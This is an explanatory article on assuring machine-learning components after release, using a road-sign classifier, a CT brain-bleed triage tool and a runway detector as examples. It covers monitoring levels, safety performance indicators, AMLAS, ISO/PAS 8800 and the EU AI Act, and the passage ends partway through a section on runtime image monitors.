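# Assuring machine-learning components in operation, with green, amber and red monitoring levels

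## Why a learned component needs assurance after release

Machine learning produces software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers use it in cars, aircraft, trains and medical equipment, mostly for jobs such as interpreting camera images, where nobody knows how to write the rules. Assurance means showing, with evidence, that software is safe enough for its job. Much of it happens before release, through testing and review. The rest has to continue for as long as the software is in use, because roads, weather, cameras and patients keep changing.

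A road-sign classifier in an automated vehicle is small by current standards, but it presents most of the difficulties of assuring a machine-learning component in operation. The software finds road signs in images from a camera behind the windscreen, sorts each one into a class such as "30 km/h limit" or "50 km/h limit", and passes the class to the part of the vehicle that sets the speed.

### The component and the system around it

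The trained model is only part of what needs assuring. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) defines an ML component as the data pipeline that turns incoming data into model inputs, the trained model and, where needed, a post-processing step that puts the output into the form other software expects. In the vehicle, the pipeline crops and rescales the image and a neural network picks the class. Post-processing may then withhold the class until several images give the same result. Similarly, an aircraft system in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) confirms an airport sign only after a required number of detections within a fixed run of images. A new camera or a bug in the cropping code can therefore make the component fail even if the model hasn't changed.

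A system can also fail after its learned component has worked correctly. In July 2026 the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be drove about 400 km with Tesla's supervised driving system. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), the car's screen showed that the system had recognised the 30 km/h signs, but it often displayed a limit of 50 km/h. Three days of driving by an advocacy group is limited evidence, and the cause is unknown. Outdated map data overriding the camera would produce this pattern, and in that case monitoring the sign classifier alone would not have revealed the fault.

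The vehicle is safety-critical because the classifier affects how it drives, which can hurt people. The same classifier would endanger nobody if it only counted signs for a maintenance survey. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the term "safety-critical" for systems that use ML models for perception and decisions in a physical machine, where those models can influence hazards and so cause harm. According to *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), a vehicle may brake or accelerate abruptly if its sign recognition mistakes one sign for another, and may drive past a crucial sign without responding if the function produces no output.

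### What testing before release leaves open

New cars in the European Union must have intelligent speed assist, which uses a camera, map data or both to show the driver the current speed limit. To be approved, a system must show the correct limit over at least 90% of a test distance of about 250 miles. The British testing organisation Thatcham Research tested three approved cars on real roads and also measured how often the system was right when the limit changed. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that the worst car was right over 91.3% of the distance, which is enough to pass, but at only 74.3% of the changes. The best car scored 98.39% and 90.3%. Cars cover most of their distance between changes of limit, so a score based on distance gives little weight to errors at the changes, when the driver needs the information.

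Thatcham is asking regulators to write a better test. This would help, but it would not settle whether the component is safe.

A learned component has no complete specification to test against. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that people use machine learning when they cannot program a function directly, whereas very high reliability in ordinary software depends on having a specification. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels count as a 30 km/h sign at every angle, under every sticker and shadow, so developers use training examples in place of a definition. Testers check the model against more examples, and the results apply, within some statistical margin, to cases that arise in the same way as the tested ones.

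Formal verification can prove that small disturbances of a given image leave a network's answer unchanged. But Bensalem and colleagues put the limit of one leading family of methods at about 10,000 hidden neurons (the internal units of a network), at a time when networks in real use had millions. Statistical methods work on larger networks but give weaker guarantees.

Operating conditions are another reason for assurance after release. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, contrast road vehicles with the Docklands Light Railway in London, which has run automatically for years with a good safety record. Barriers keep people off its tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic, but roads have no such protections. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page of a car manual, lists problems with rain, snow, fog, bent signs, partly hidden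 signs, and signs attached to other vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) adds missing, vandalised and wrongly placed signs. Both lists are sensible, but neither can be complete, and the conditions on them also occur in combination.

Changing conditions can spoil a test result even when the model stays exactly the same. Bensalem and colleagues define a classifier's failure probability as a sum over all possible inputs:

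failure probability = Σ p(x) · e(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of meeting input x in use, and e(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The model determines e, but p depends on the conditions in which the model is used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier misreads 1% of signs in clear air and 30% in fog. If 2% of signs appear in fog, it misreads about 1.6% of signs overall. If the car moves to a valley where 20% of signs appear in fog, the classifier misreads 6.8%. The developers' test result was correct for the original conditions, but it no longer describes how often the classifier fails in use.

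The software may show no sign that a learned component has become less accurate. A classifier outputs a class for every image, along with a score that people tend to take as its confidence. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, note that a model can lose accuracy on changed data while its confidence stays high. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, call the result silent failure, in which the system stays available and returns technically valid answers while their quality falls. A car can therefore have the wrong speed limit even though its code runs as written, without crashing or reporting an error.

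### Terms for a component in service

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. For the sign classifier, it might be public roads in Germany, in daylight, without heavy fog, at up to 130 km/h. The term comes from the car industry, and the European aviation safety agency now applies a version of the concept to individual ML components. An ODD is hard to write because conditions such as "heavy fog" have to be defined as something a sensor can measure. As McDermid and colleagues point out, it is also unrealistic to assume that the vehicle will always stay inside its ODD, so they ask for a plan for what happens outside it.

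Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component receives in service and the data used to train it. It may change only how images look, as when a new lens softens every edge, or it may change what they show, as when a road authority introduces a sign that did not exist when the developers collected their examples. Either can happen well inside the ODD. Shift also differs from error. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) stress in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that a model may handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones.

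Ground truth is the correct answer, in this case the limit the sign actually shows. The vehicle needs the classifier because it does not have the ground truth while driving. A person can label stored images later, or a survey crew can check the signs on a route, but both methods cost money and provide the answer days or months after the car has acted. This delay causes much of the difficulty of assurance in service.

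A monitor watches a component's inputs, internal signals or outputs and raises alerts. Some monitors check whether conditions lie inside the ODD, some look for unfamiliar inputs, and some look for signs that the model itself is failing. The simplest need no machine learning. For example, all three cars in the Thatcham test displayed speed limits that do not legally exist in Britain, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) quotes a Thatcham engineer who wants systems to filter out such readings. A list of legal limits would be enough to do this, but it would let through a 50 displayed in a 30 zone, which is the more common kind of danger. At the other extreme, Bensalem and colleagues observe that a monitor that raises a warning on every input makes the network safe but useless. There is little evidence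 on how monitors perform in real operation. Of 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, Naveed and colleagues found nine that evaluated it in live production.

A fallback is a simpler or safer mode that takes over when the component is not trusted. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025), a statistical test compares each sign image with training images of the predicted class. If the p-value drops below a threshold such as 0.01, meaning that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance, the vehicle switches to adaptive cruise control as its fallback.

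Shadow mode means running a component on live data without letting its output affect the system. A developer with a retrained sign classifier might install it alongside the old one for a month. Both process the same images, but only the old one influences the vehicle's speed. Engineers then study the cases where the two disagree. This does not make road users less safe, but it cannot show how the vehicle would have behaved if it had followed the new classifier.

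A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case for the sign classifier might claim that the vehicle misreads speed limits rarely enough to be safe on German roads in daylight, cite the test results, and assume that fog is rare and sign designs are stable. Because such assumptions can become false at any time after release, the safety case needs continued checking. *CUBICS* (2026) describes this as continuous safety assurance, which means monitoring the system in operation, looking for places where the argument no longer holds, and updating the argument.

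Regulators have also moved toward assurance after release. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, built around a safety case. Manufacturers must also monitor and report performance continuously after deployment, according to UN News (2026). A session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

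### Milliseconds and weeks

Two quite different decisions go by the name of monitoring, and it pays to keep them apart.

One decision during operation is whether to trust a single output. A camera that takes 30 images a second delivers a new image every 33 milliseconds, and the vehicle has that long, or a few times that long, to accept the output, discard it, wait for another image or switch to a fallback. It can use the current image, the last few images and the model's internal signals, but it has no ground truth to check the output against.

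The other decision is whether the component is still good enough to be in the vehicle. This takes weeks because it requires many cases, preferably with ground truth for some of them. The people responsible can then retrain the model, narrow the ODD, or take the component out of service.

Checks on single outputs and monthly checks on labelled samples catch different problems. Suppose a road authority changes the typeface on its signs, and the classifier goes from misreading one sign in 200 to misreading one in 20. A check on single outputs can miss this, because every image may look ordinary and every score may be high. In a sample of 200 labelled signs, though, engineers would expect about ten errors instead of one. If mud covers the lens for ten minutes on a wet evening, only a fast check is useful, because the monthly figures will hardly change and the danger will have been over for weeks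 by the time anyone computes them.

Fast monitoring and the slower review of the safety case also inform each other. Vardal and colleagues allow one alert to trigger both an immediate fallback and a later review of whether the safety case still holds. If a fast monitor suddenly rejects twice as many images as it did last month, the increase is evidence about the component, whether or not any single rejection was correct.

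### Green, amber and red

An on/off alert leaves little room between carrying on and stopping, so traffic-light schemes add a middle step. Each scheme has a measured quantity, two thresholds that divide its range into green, amber and red, and a response fixed in advance for each colour. In Vardal and colleagues' example, the quantity is the sign classifier's accuracy and the thresholds are 70% and 40%. The vehicle drives normally above 70%, limits its top speed between 40% and 70%, and stops or hands over to a person below 40%. Since the vehicle has no ground truth, it has to estimate which band the accuracy is in.

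The alert level is the colour currently in force, and an escalation is a move to closer supervision or tighter limits when that level rises. The name "traffic-light scheme" refers only to the colour code, not to signals at road junctions, although the running example is a device that classifies road signs. A hospital can use a traffic-light scheme for software that reads X-rays.

Each monitoring level needs a quantity to monitor, a stated threshold and an agreed response. Without an agreed response, the operator has to improvise, and without a stated threshold, people argue about whether to act. The quantity can describe a single image or a longer period of operation. Amber for a single image might mean that the vehicle keeps to the lower of two plausible speed limits until the next sign, while amber for last month's error rate might mean that people check more of the stored images.

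### Condition now, and danger of the application

People also grade ML components by how much harm a failure could do in a given application. The developer sets this grade before the component is used. It is easy to confuse with the monitoring levels, especially when both use the same colours.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) gives an example of a system that detects and classifies airport signs from camera images. If the system only informs a pilot who keeps watching the airfield and controls the aircraft, failure has minor effects, and the design can receive assurance level D. Aviation uses these levels to set how rigorous development must be, with A the strictest. If the system supports fully autonomous taxiing, the same kind of output helps to steer the aircraft and keep it off an active runway, and the level rises to B or A, depending on the category of aircraft.

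The alert level changes with fog or a month of good performance, but the level set by what the component is used for does not. If a sign classifier only displays the speed limit to an attentive driver, blanking the display may be a sufficient response to a red alert. If the classifier controls the speed, amber may already be reason to slow down. Even at green, the version that controls the speed may need more routine checking by people than the display version does at amber.

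## Deciding what to monitor from hazards, assumptions and legal duties

Safety engineers decide what to monitor by starting from the harm. They name a hazard and write a requirement that limits how far the component may contribute to it. Then they find the assumptions behind the argument that the component meets the requirement, and look for something measurable that would change if one of those assumptions stopped being true. A road-sign classifier and its camera produce too many measurements to watch, including image brightness, a score for every class, processing time and chip temperature, and a team that starts from this list tends to monitor whatever is easy to log.

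### From a missed speed sign to a measurement

The hazard here is that the vehicle passes a 30 km/h sign without registering it and continues at 50 km/h. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) derive a requirement for a similar case, missed stop signs. They ask how many misses per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver, and then how many signs the vehicle passes over that distance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one missed speed sign per 1,000 miles is acceptable and that the vehicle passes 500 speed signs over that distance. It may then miss one sign in 500, or 0.2%.

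The camera takes many images of each sign, so Paterson and colleagues turn the limit into a requirement on images. The detector must find the stop sign, in its correct location, in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers that distance in just under six seconds, and a camera recording 30 images a second takes about 170. Getting 95% of them right seems more than enough.

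Reading 95% of images correctly is enough only if the errors are spread across different signs. A classifier that reads every image of 95 signs and no image of another five also reaches 95%, but it misses 5% of signs, which is 25 times the limit. Real errors cluster like this because a branch or a bank of fog hides the same sign in image after image. Engineers therefore have to check accuracy sign by sign, and the safety case has to state the assumption that misreadings rarely last for a whole approach. A vehicle can look for failures of this assumption without ground truth by counting the signs on its map that the camera never reported. Some of those will be map errors, but a sudden rise on one route or in one kind of weather is worth investigating.

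The 80 metres depend on assumptions too, in this case about speed and braking. Slowing from speed v₁ to speed v₂ over a distance d takes a steady deceleration of

a = (v₁² − v₂²) / 2d

A vehicle must decelerate at about 0.8 m/s² to slow from 50 to 30 km/h in 80 metres, which is gentle braking. Slowing from 100 to 50 km/h in the same distance takes about 3.6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road and may be impossible on ice. The same classifier with the same error rate can therefore be safe in a town and unsafe on an icy country road. The things to monitor here are the vehicle's speed and tyre grip, neither of which is a property of the neural network.

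For fog, tests can supply the threshold. Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how often the detector finds signs, how often its detections are right and how well it places them. In an illustrative plot, the score drops below 0.90 once the simulated fog passes a level of 0.5. The developer can then argue in the safety case that fog in the ODD stays below that level, and the vehicle can monitor the fog. But 0.5 is a test setting, whereas a vehicle or a weather service estimates visibility in metres, so somebody has to show which visibility corresponds to 0.5 before the threshold can be used on the road.

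False detections need the same treatment, because a vehicle that brakes for a sign that isn't there may cause a rear-end collision. Paterson and colleagues allow a false stop sign in less than 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 1% would still produce a false detection about every three seconds, so the requirement relies on post-processing that waits for several detections. An advertising board that looks like a sign may cause a false detection in every frame and so get past this step. Data from many vehicles can reveal the problem, since they will all brake at the same spot.

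Requirements need precise wording if monitors are to be built from them. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example published by the British standards body BSI, gives the limit on false detections as "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Presumably the detector must report no stop sign in more than 99% of frames without one. Read literally, the requirement permits false detections in up to 99% of those frames, and a monitor built on that reading would almost never raise an alert.

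### A missed brain bleed

Some hospitals use software that checks head CT scans for bleeding and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every scan, so the main hazard is delay when the software misses a bleed and the patient waits in the ordinary queue.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hospital scans 1,000 heads a month, 100 of them show a bleed, and the software is required to flag 95% of these. The software then leaves about five patients with bleeds in the ordinary queue each month, and the safety case has to include a reason why this is tolerable. The reason might be that a radiologist reads every unflagged scan within an hour, which is an assumption about staffing. If the night shift is one doctor short and the wait grows to four hours, the same five misses become much more dangerous, although the software performs exactly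 as it did in testing. The waiting time of unflagged scans is therefore one of the most useful things to monitor, and the hospital probably records it already.

Other assumptions concern the model. The safety case will assume that scans resemble those in the tests. Each scan's file records the scanner model and slice thickness, so the software can check both before it analyses the scan. The safety case will also assume that radiologists read unflagged scans as carefully as they would without the software, which is harder to observe. Shorter reading times for unflagged scans might mean that radiologists trust the software too much, or only that normal scans take less time to read.

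The hospital has an advantage over the car because ground truth arrives within hours, in the radiologist's report. Staff can count missed flags every week. The count leaves out bleeds that both the software and the radiologist missed, which are found only if the patient gets worse or returns.

Teams will not think of every hazard in advance. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support tool for prostate cancer, in clinical trials and clinical use, whose deployment revealed hazards its designers had not identified. In one case, the tool classified a case correctly but marked too little of the tissue. A brain-bleed detector could similarly flag the right scan but highlight only one of two bleeds. A monitor that counts missed flags would record this as a success. Finding such cases requires people who know the clinical work. In another project that Paterson and colleagues discuss, on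 dosing for sepsis, clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe.

### Five things to write down

A monitoring plan needs more than a list of assumptions and signals. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (July 2026), a survey of robots and other machines that use learned models to act physically, sets out five fields for each monitored condition: the assumption or constraint; the signal and how often it updates; the threshold or rule that shows the assumption no longer holds; the response and its deadline; and the authority that confirms or resolves the event. The survey proposes these fields on engineering grounds and does not test whether teams that use them catch more failures. The table below fills them in for the car and the hospital with invented values, and choosing real thresholds is a separate problem.

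| Assumption | Signal and update rate | Threshold | Response and deadline | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog stays below the tested level | Visibility estimated from camera images, every second | Under 150 m in two successive estimates | Vehicle slows and ignores higher limits, within 1 second | Vehicle software |
| Misreadings rarely last for a whole approach | Mapped signs that cameras never reported, totalled weekly across the fleet | More than 1 in 500 | Engineers inspect stored images, within 5 working days | Manufacturer's safety manager |
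| Scans match the tested scanner settings | Slice thickness in the file, every scan | Outside the tested range | Software sends the scan to the urgent list, before the next scan | Software, then the lead radiographer |
| Radiologists read unflagged scans within an hour | Longest current wait, every 5 minutes | Over 45 minutes | Second radiologist starts reading, within 15 minutes | Duty radiologist |

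The deadline is the field that most often reveals a bad plan. The survey points out that detecting an anomaly is useless if the response comes too late for anyone to intervene safely. If the visibility estimate updated every two seconds and the software waited for three low values in a row, it would need up to six seconds to react. By then, a car at 50 km/h would have driven the whole 80 metres and passed the sign. Similarly, the radiologists' threshold is 45 minutes rather than 60 because the second doctor needs the remaining 15 minutes.

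A monitoring plan can easily leave unclear who has authority to act. In the hospital, if the plan names "the radiology department", no particular person has a reason to act at three in the morning. In the car, nobody can confirm an alert within a second, so the software must have permission to act alone, and the manufacturer must decide beforehand who may change that permission.

According to the survey, monitors can also fail because of incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted services or too many alerts, and designers should specify what happens in such cases. For example, if the visibility estimate freezes at "clear", it will still read "clear" when the vehicle drives into fog. A missing or old value should therefore trigger the same response as a bad one. The survey also recommends that protection inside the machine keep working when a remote service fails.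 The fog check must therefore run on the vehicle, though a remote server can count missed signs across the fleet.

### Safety performance indicators

The weekly count of unreported signs is an example of a safety performance indicator (SPI), a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Crossing the threshold is evidence that the claim is false. The vehicle's safety case might claim that the vehicle misses or misreads at most one speed sign in 500. In a random sample of 2,000 signs from the road, labelled by people, an error rate of one in 500 would produce about four errors. Finding 12 would be very strong evidence against the claim, because that rate would produce 12 or more errors only about once in a thousand such samples.

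Most of the numbers on an engineering dashboard are not SPIs, because no claim in the safety case depends on them. A camera's frame rate, for example, may fall without making any claim false. But if the safety case claims that the vehicle gets at least 100 images of every sign, the frame rate becomes an SPI.

An SPI is useful because it can cross its threshold without anyone getting hurt. When it does, the people responsible no longer have a good argument for operating the component as they do. They may repair the component, restrict its use until the claim is true again, or find other evidence that the system is still safe. They could also quietly raise the threshold, which is a good reason to have someone outside the development team approve threshold changes.

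*In use monitoring of AVs*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, bases its proposed approval scheme for automated vehicles on this link between monitoring and argument. Every manufacturer would have to meet common minimum monitoring requirements and specify any further monitoring its own safety case needs. The common requirements let a regulator compare manufacturers, and the further monitoring covers things a general list would leave out, such as one company's reliance on maps. The approval authority would audit the manufacturer's safety management before approval and periodically afterwards.

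Lagging indicators measure harm, or failures close to it, after they have happened. Examples are collisions in which the vehicle was above the speed limit and patients treated late because the software missed a bleed. These indicators measure what people care about, but the events are rare. Leading indicators change earlier. For the car, they include the share of driving in dense fog, disagreements between camera and map, and how often drivers correct the speed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives similar examples for robots, such as rising uncertainty, more frequent interventions by safety filters and longer task times, any of which may show that the margin is shrinking before a failure.

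Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on the event it is compared with. For example, the rate of misread signs rises after fog sets in but before collisions occur. A team should therefore be able to explain how each leading indicator connects to harm, which can be difficult. Suppose drivers correct the vehicle's speed half as often as last year. The classifier may have improved, or the drivers may have stopped paying attention, which would make the vehicle more dangerous even though the indicator improved. The team could find out which explanation is right by testing the classifier on a labelled sample of signs.

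Good lagging figures are weak evidence too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that an absence of recorded harm may come from limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or luck. It recommends recording near misses, unexpected stops, human corrections and tasks completed successfully but unsafely, together with the amount of use. The amount of use matters because ten corrections over 1,000 km is a much higher rate than ten over a million km.

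### What AMLAS asks for at deployment

The stop-sign requirements above come from AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method developed at the University of York. Its six stages run from defining the component's scope through requirements, data, training and verification to deployment, and each produces part of the safety case. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, so it does not directly cover a component that keeps learning in service.

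Engineers start the deployment stage by logging their assumptions about the hardware the model will run on, the sensors that will feed it, the software libraries it will use and the inputs it will receive. They also record how the system will detect that it has left the conditions in which they can justify its safety. They then check the real hardware and software against the log. If something differs, such as a newer version of a library, they have to show that the difference does not undermine the safety requirements.

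Engineers then test the component inside the system. In the stop-sign example, the hardware is as planned but needs a lighter software library than the one used in development. Converting the model for this library stores its internal numbers with less precision, which may make the model less accurate, so engineers repeat the verification tests on the deployed version. Finally, they write the deployment part of the safety argument. They repeat the whole stage for every later update.

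AMLAS calls for online monitoring to check whether the component meets its safety requirements during operation, and for recovery mechanisms, such as switching to another component, when it doesn't. Without ground truth, the car has to estimate the component's performance from indirect evidence such as fog or disagreement with the map.

The method also requires offline monitoring, which checks whether the requirements still suit the conditions of use. Suppose a city removes most of its 30 km/h signs and makes 30 the general limit, with signs only at the city boundary. The classifier can still meet its requirement by reading 95% of the frames that contain a sign, while a car that starts inside the city drives at 50 km/h. Checking the classifier's output would not reveal the problem, so someone has to notice the change in the traffic rules and reopen the hazard analysis, as the developers of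 the prostate tool did after deployment.

The log of assumptions is both the list of things to monitor and the evidence that the list is complete. The second use is the method's weak point, because the log contains only the assumptions that somebody thought of. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that assuring the completeness of an ODD is still a research problem and that their work on assurance throughout a component's life is continuing. Researchers have applied AMLAS to the sepsis tool, to emergency braking for pedestrians and to a wildfire alert system. These projects show that teams can build the argument, but not that components assured this way fail less often.

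### Standards for vehicles and for AI in safety functions

AMLAS is voluntary, and so are the main technical standards. For road vehicles, the central document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO, the international standards organisation, published in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", a type of document that needs less agreement than a full international standard. A carmaker has to follow it only if a law or contract requires it.

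Clause 14 covers measures during operation. These include planning, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, technical safety measures, guidance for safe use, collection of field data, and evaluation of the risks those data reveal. The clause ends with countermeasures and with retraining, revalidating, re-approving and redeploying the model. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the specification calls for continuous monitoring and mechanisms for responding to unacceptable risks, and it requires re-approval before a modified system returns to operation.

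Planning for monitoring has to start during design. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify the safety requirements needed to support measures during operation, and to report the AI system's known weaknesses to the people who design the rest of the vehicle. In the BSI example, software in front of the sign detector may reject images that are too dark, too noisy or damaged by dead pixels, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state. The detector's developers can then assume a minimum image quality, and the number of rejected images shows how often that assumption fails. The BSI example stops at verification and does not work through clause 14.

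ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on designing metrics and thresholds but gives no set of values. In the introduction, ISO explains that applications of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low risk. The standard assumes that engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this is not the case for "level 3" systems, which drive by themselves but may ask the driver to take over. If so, a carmaker can follow clause 14 and still have no defensible number at which amber should begin.

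Outside the car industry, the general document is *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469), which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in January 2024. It describes risks, methods and processes for using AI inside a safety function, and for using conventional functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. As a technical report, it contains no requirements that a company could claim to comply with.

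Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to change this. Part 1, subtitled "Requirements", entered the work programme in May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft in 2026, and its comment period closed on 11 April. Even after publication, a technical specification remains voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. ISO/IEC's stated scope for the series covers properties, risk factors, methods and architectures but does not mention alert colours.

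### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed its approach to machine learning in a series of concept papers. In the second issue, from March 2024, EASA asks applicants to decide which data to record in service and to use them to check that their design assumptions still hold. Applicants choose the values themselves. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Concept papers and proposals are not binding. Even adopted material of this kind usually describes one accepted way to comply with the law, and a manufacturer may propose another.

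The European Commission makes the binding rules, and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will influence them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both the Act and the EU's basic law on civil aviation in July 2026. When the Commission adopts certain new aviation rules on AI safety components, it must now take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, logging and human oversight. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), future technical rules will also apply the Act's requirements to motor vehicles and machinery.

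### Articles 26 and 72 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, but its main monitoring duties were not yet in practical effect at the end of 2026, and they do not apply directly to cars or aircraft. The European Union's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (2024) requires the provider of a high-risk system to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. The provider is the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its name. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still complies with the Act, and the monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

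Article 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers, such as the hospital that uses the brain-bleed detector, to assign human oversight to competent people, monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions and pass relevant information back to the provider. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. If the instructions do not mention waiting times for unflagged scans, a hospital could follow them and never check the assumption its patients depend on.

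The July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. The obligations of providers and deployers now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). According to National Law Review, those products include medical devices, so the later date applies to the brain-bleed detector.

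Article 72 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so on a plain reading it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so the duty has little practical effect until those rules apply. The European Union also dropped its plan for a compulsory monitoring template. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. EU law on medical devices already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

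A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a detector before August 2028 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives manufacturers a reason to avoid retraining, even when it may be the right response to a decline in accuracy, because they must meet all the new duties if retraining counts as a significant change.

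Articles 26 and 72 do not apply directly to the speed-sign classifier. The Act leaves cars, aircraft and trains mainly under their own sectors' laws, and the amendment did the same for machinery. For machinery, the Commission has to write rules that reflect Article 72 and apply by August 2028, but for the other sectors it has to take into account only the design requirements, which do not include Article 72. A carmaker's duty to monitor in service therefore has to come from vehicle law, such as the UN regulation on driverless systems adopted in June 2026.

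Neither article mentions green, amber or red levels or gives a numerical threshold. A provider can satisfy the wording of Article 72 with a traffic-light scheme, a single alarm or a monthly report, as long as the data show whether the system still complies.

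## Checking single inputs and outputs while the system runs

A fast monitor has to check each output without ground truth, so it measures something that tends to accompany errors, such as bad weather, a strange image or an unusual signal inside the network. None of these coincides exactly with errors, so every fast monitor accepts some wrong outputs and rejects some correct ones.

### Three kinds of monitor

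Dario and colleagues sort fast monitors by the threat they address. ODD monitors deal with conditions outside the specified range. Most are fixed rules on sensor values, such as a minimum visibility of 150 metres.

Out-of-distribution monitors detect inputs that differ from the training data even though the conditions are inside the ODD. For example, a sign classifier's ODD may include low winter sun, while its training set contains hardly any images taken in that light.

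Out-of-model-scope monitors are meant to detect the model's own mistakes. A model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right, so two models trained on the same images can have different scopes. If the classifier reads a clean, well-lit 30 km/h sign as 80, the image is inside the ODD and similar to the training data, but outside the model's scope.

Many researchers use "out-of-distribution detection" for methods that analyse signals inside the network, but Dario and colleagues classify these methods as out-of-model-scope monitors. An unusual internal signal may come from a strange image or from a model that misinterprets an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish between the two. In their scheme, an out-of-distribution monitor uses only the input, perhaps with data from other sensors, and can run before the model does.

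One monitor of each kind was built for a network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. Other software would then work out the aircraft's position from the runway's place in the image.

### A range check on position and attitude

The runway detector's ODD includes a cone of positions from which aircraft normally approach and limits on the aircraft's attitude (how it is tilted and turned).

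| Quantity | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

Satellite navigation can supply the position, and inertial sensors can supply the attitude. The monitor compares the six values for each image with their limits and rejects the image if any value is outside its limits. For example, it rejects an image taken two miles out at a roll of 12°, even if the runway is clearly visible. Engineers can read such a rule, test it at its limits and certify it, which is much harder with a monitor that learns from data.

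The limits should reflect what the model can handle. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, set limits for a network that detects people on a landing site from a drone. The drone could fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second. The network's ODD was narrower, at 20 to 50 metres and up to 10 metres per second, because people shrink to a few pixels at greater heights and speed blurs the image. They based these limits on the available training data and engineering judgement. The European aviation agency's definition of an ODD also allows the range of one quantity to depend on another, so a speed limit could be tighter at low altitude, where the ground moves through the image faster.

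A range check covers only measured quantities. The runway detector's ODD also requires clear daylight, no fog or rain, and a fully visible runway. The image files contained no weather data, so Dario and colleagues' monitor checked none of these conditions and could not detect that a foggy image was outside the ODD.

### Limits on brightness, saturation, entropy and edges

The out-of-distribution monitor in the runway test reduces each image to four numbers. They measure its brightness, how strong its colours are (saturation), how varied its pixel values are (entropy) and how many sharp boundaries it contains (the edge measure).

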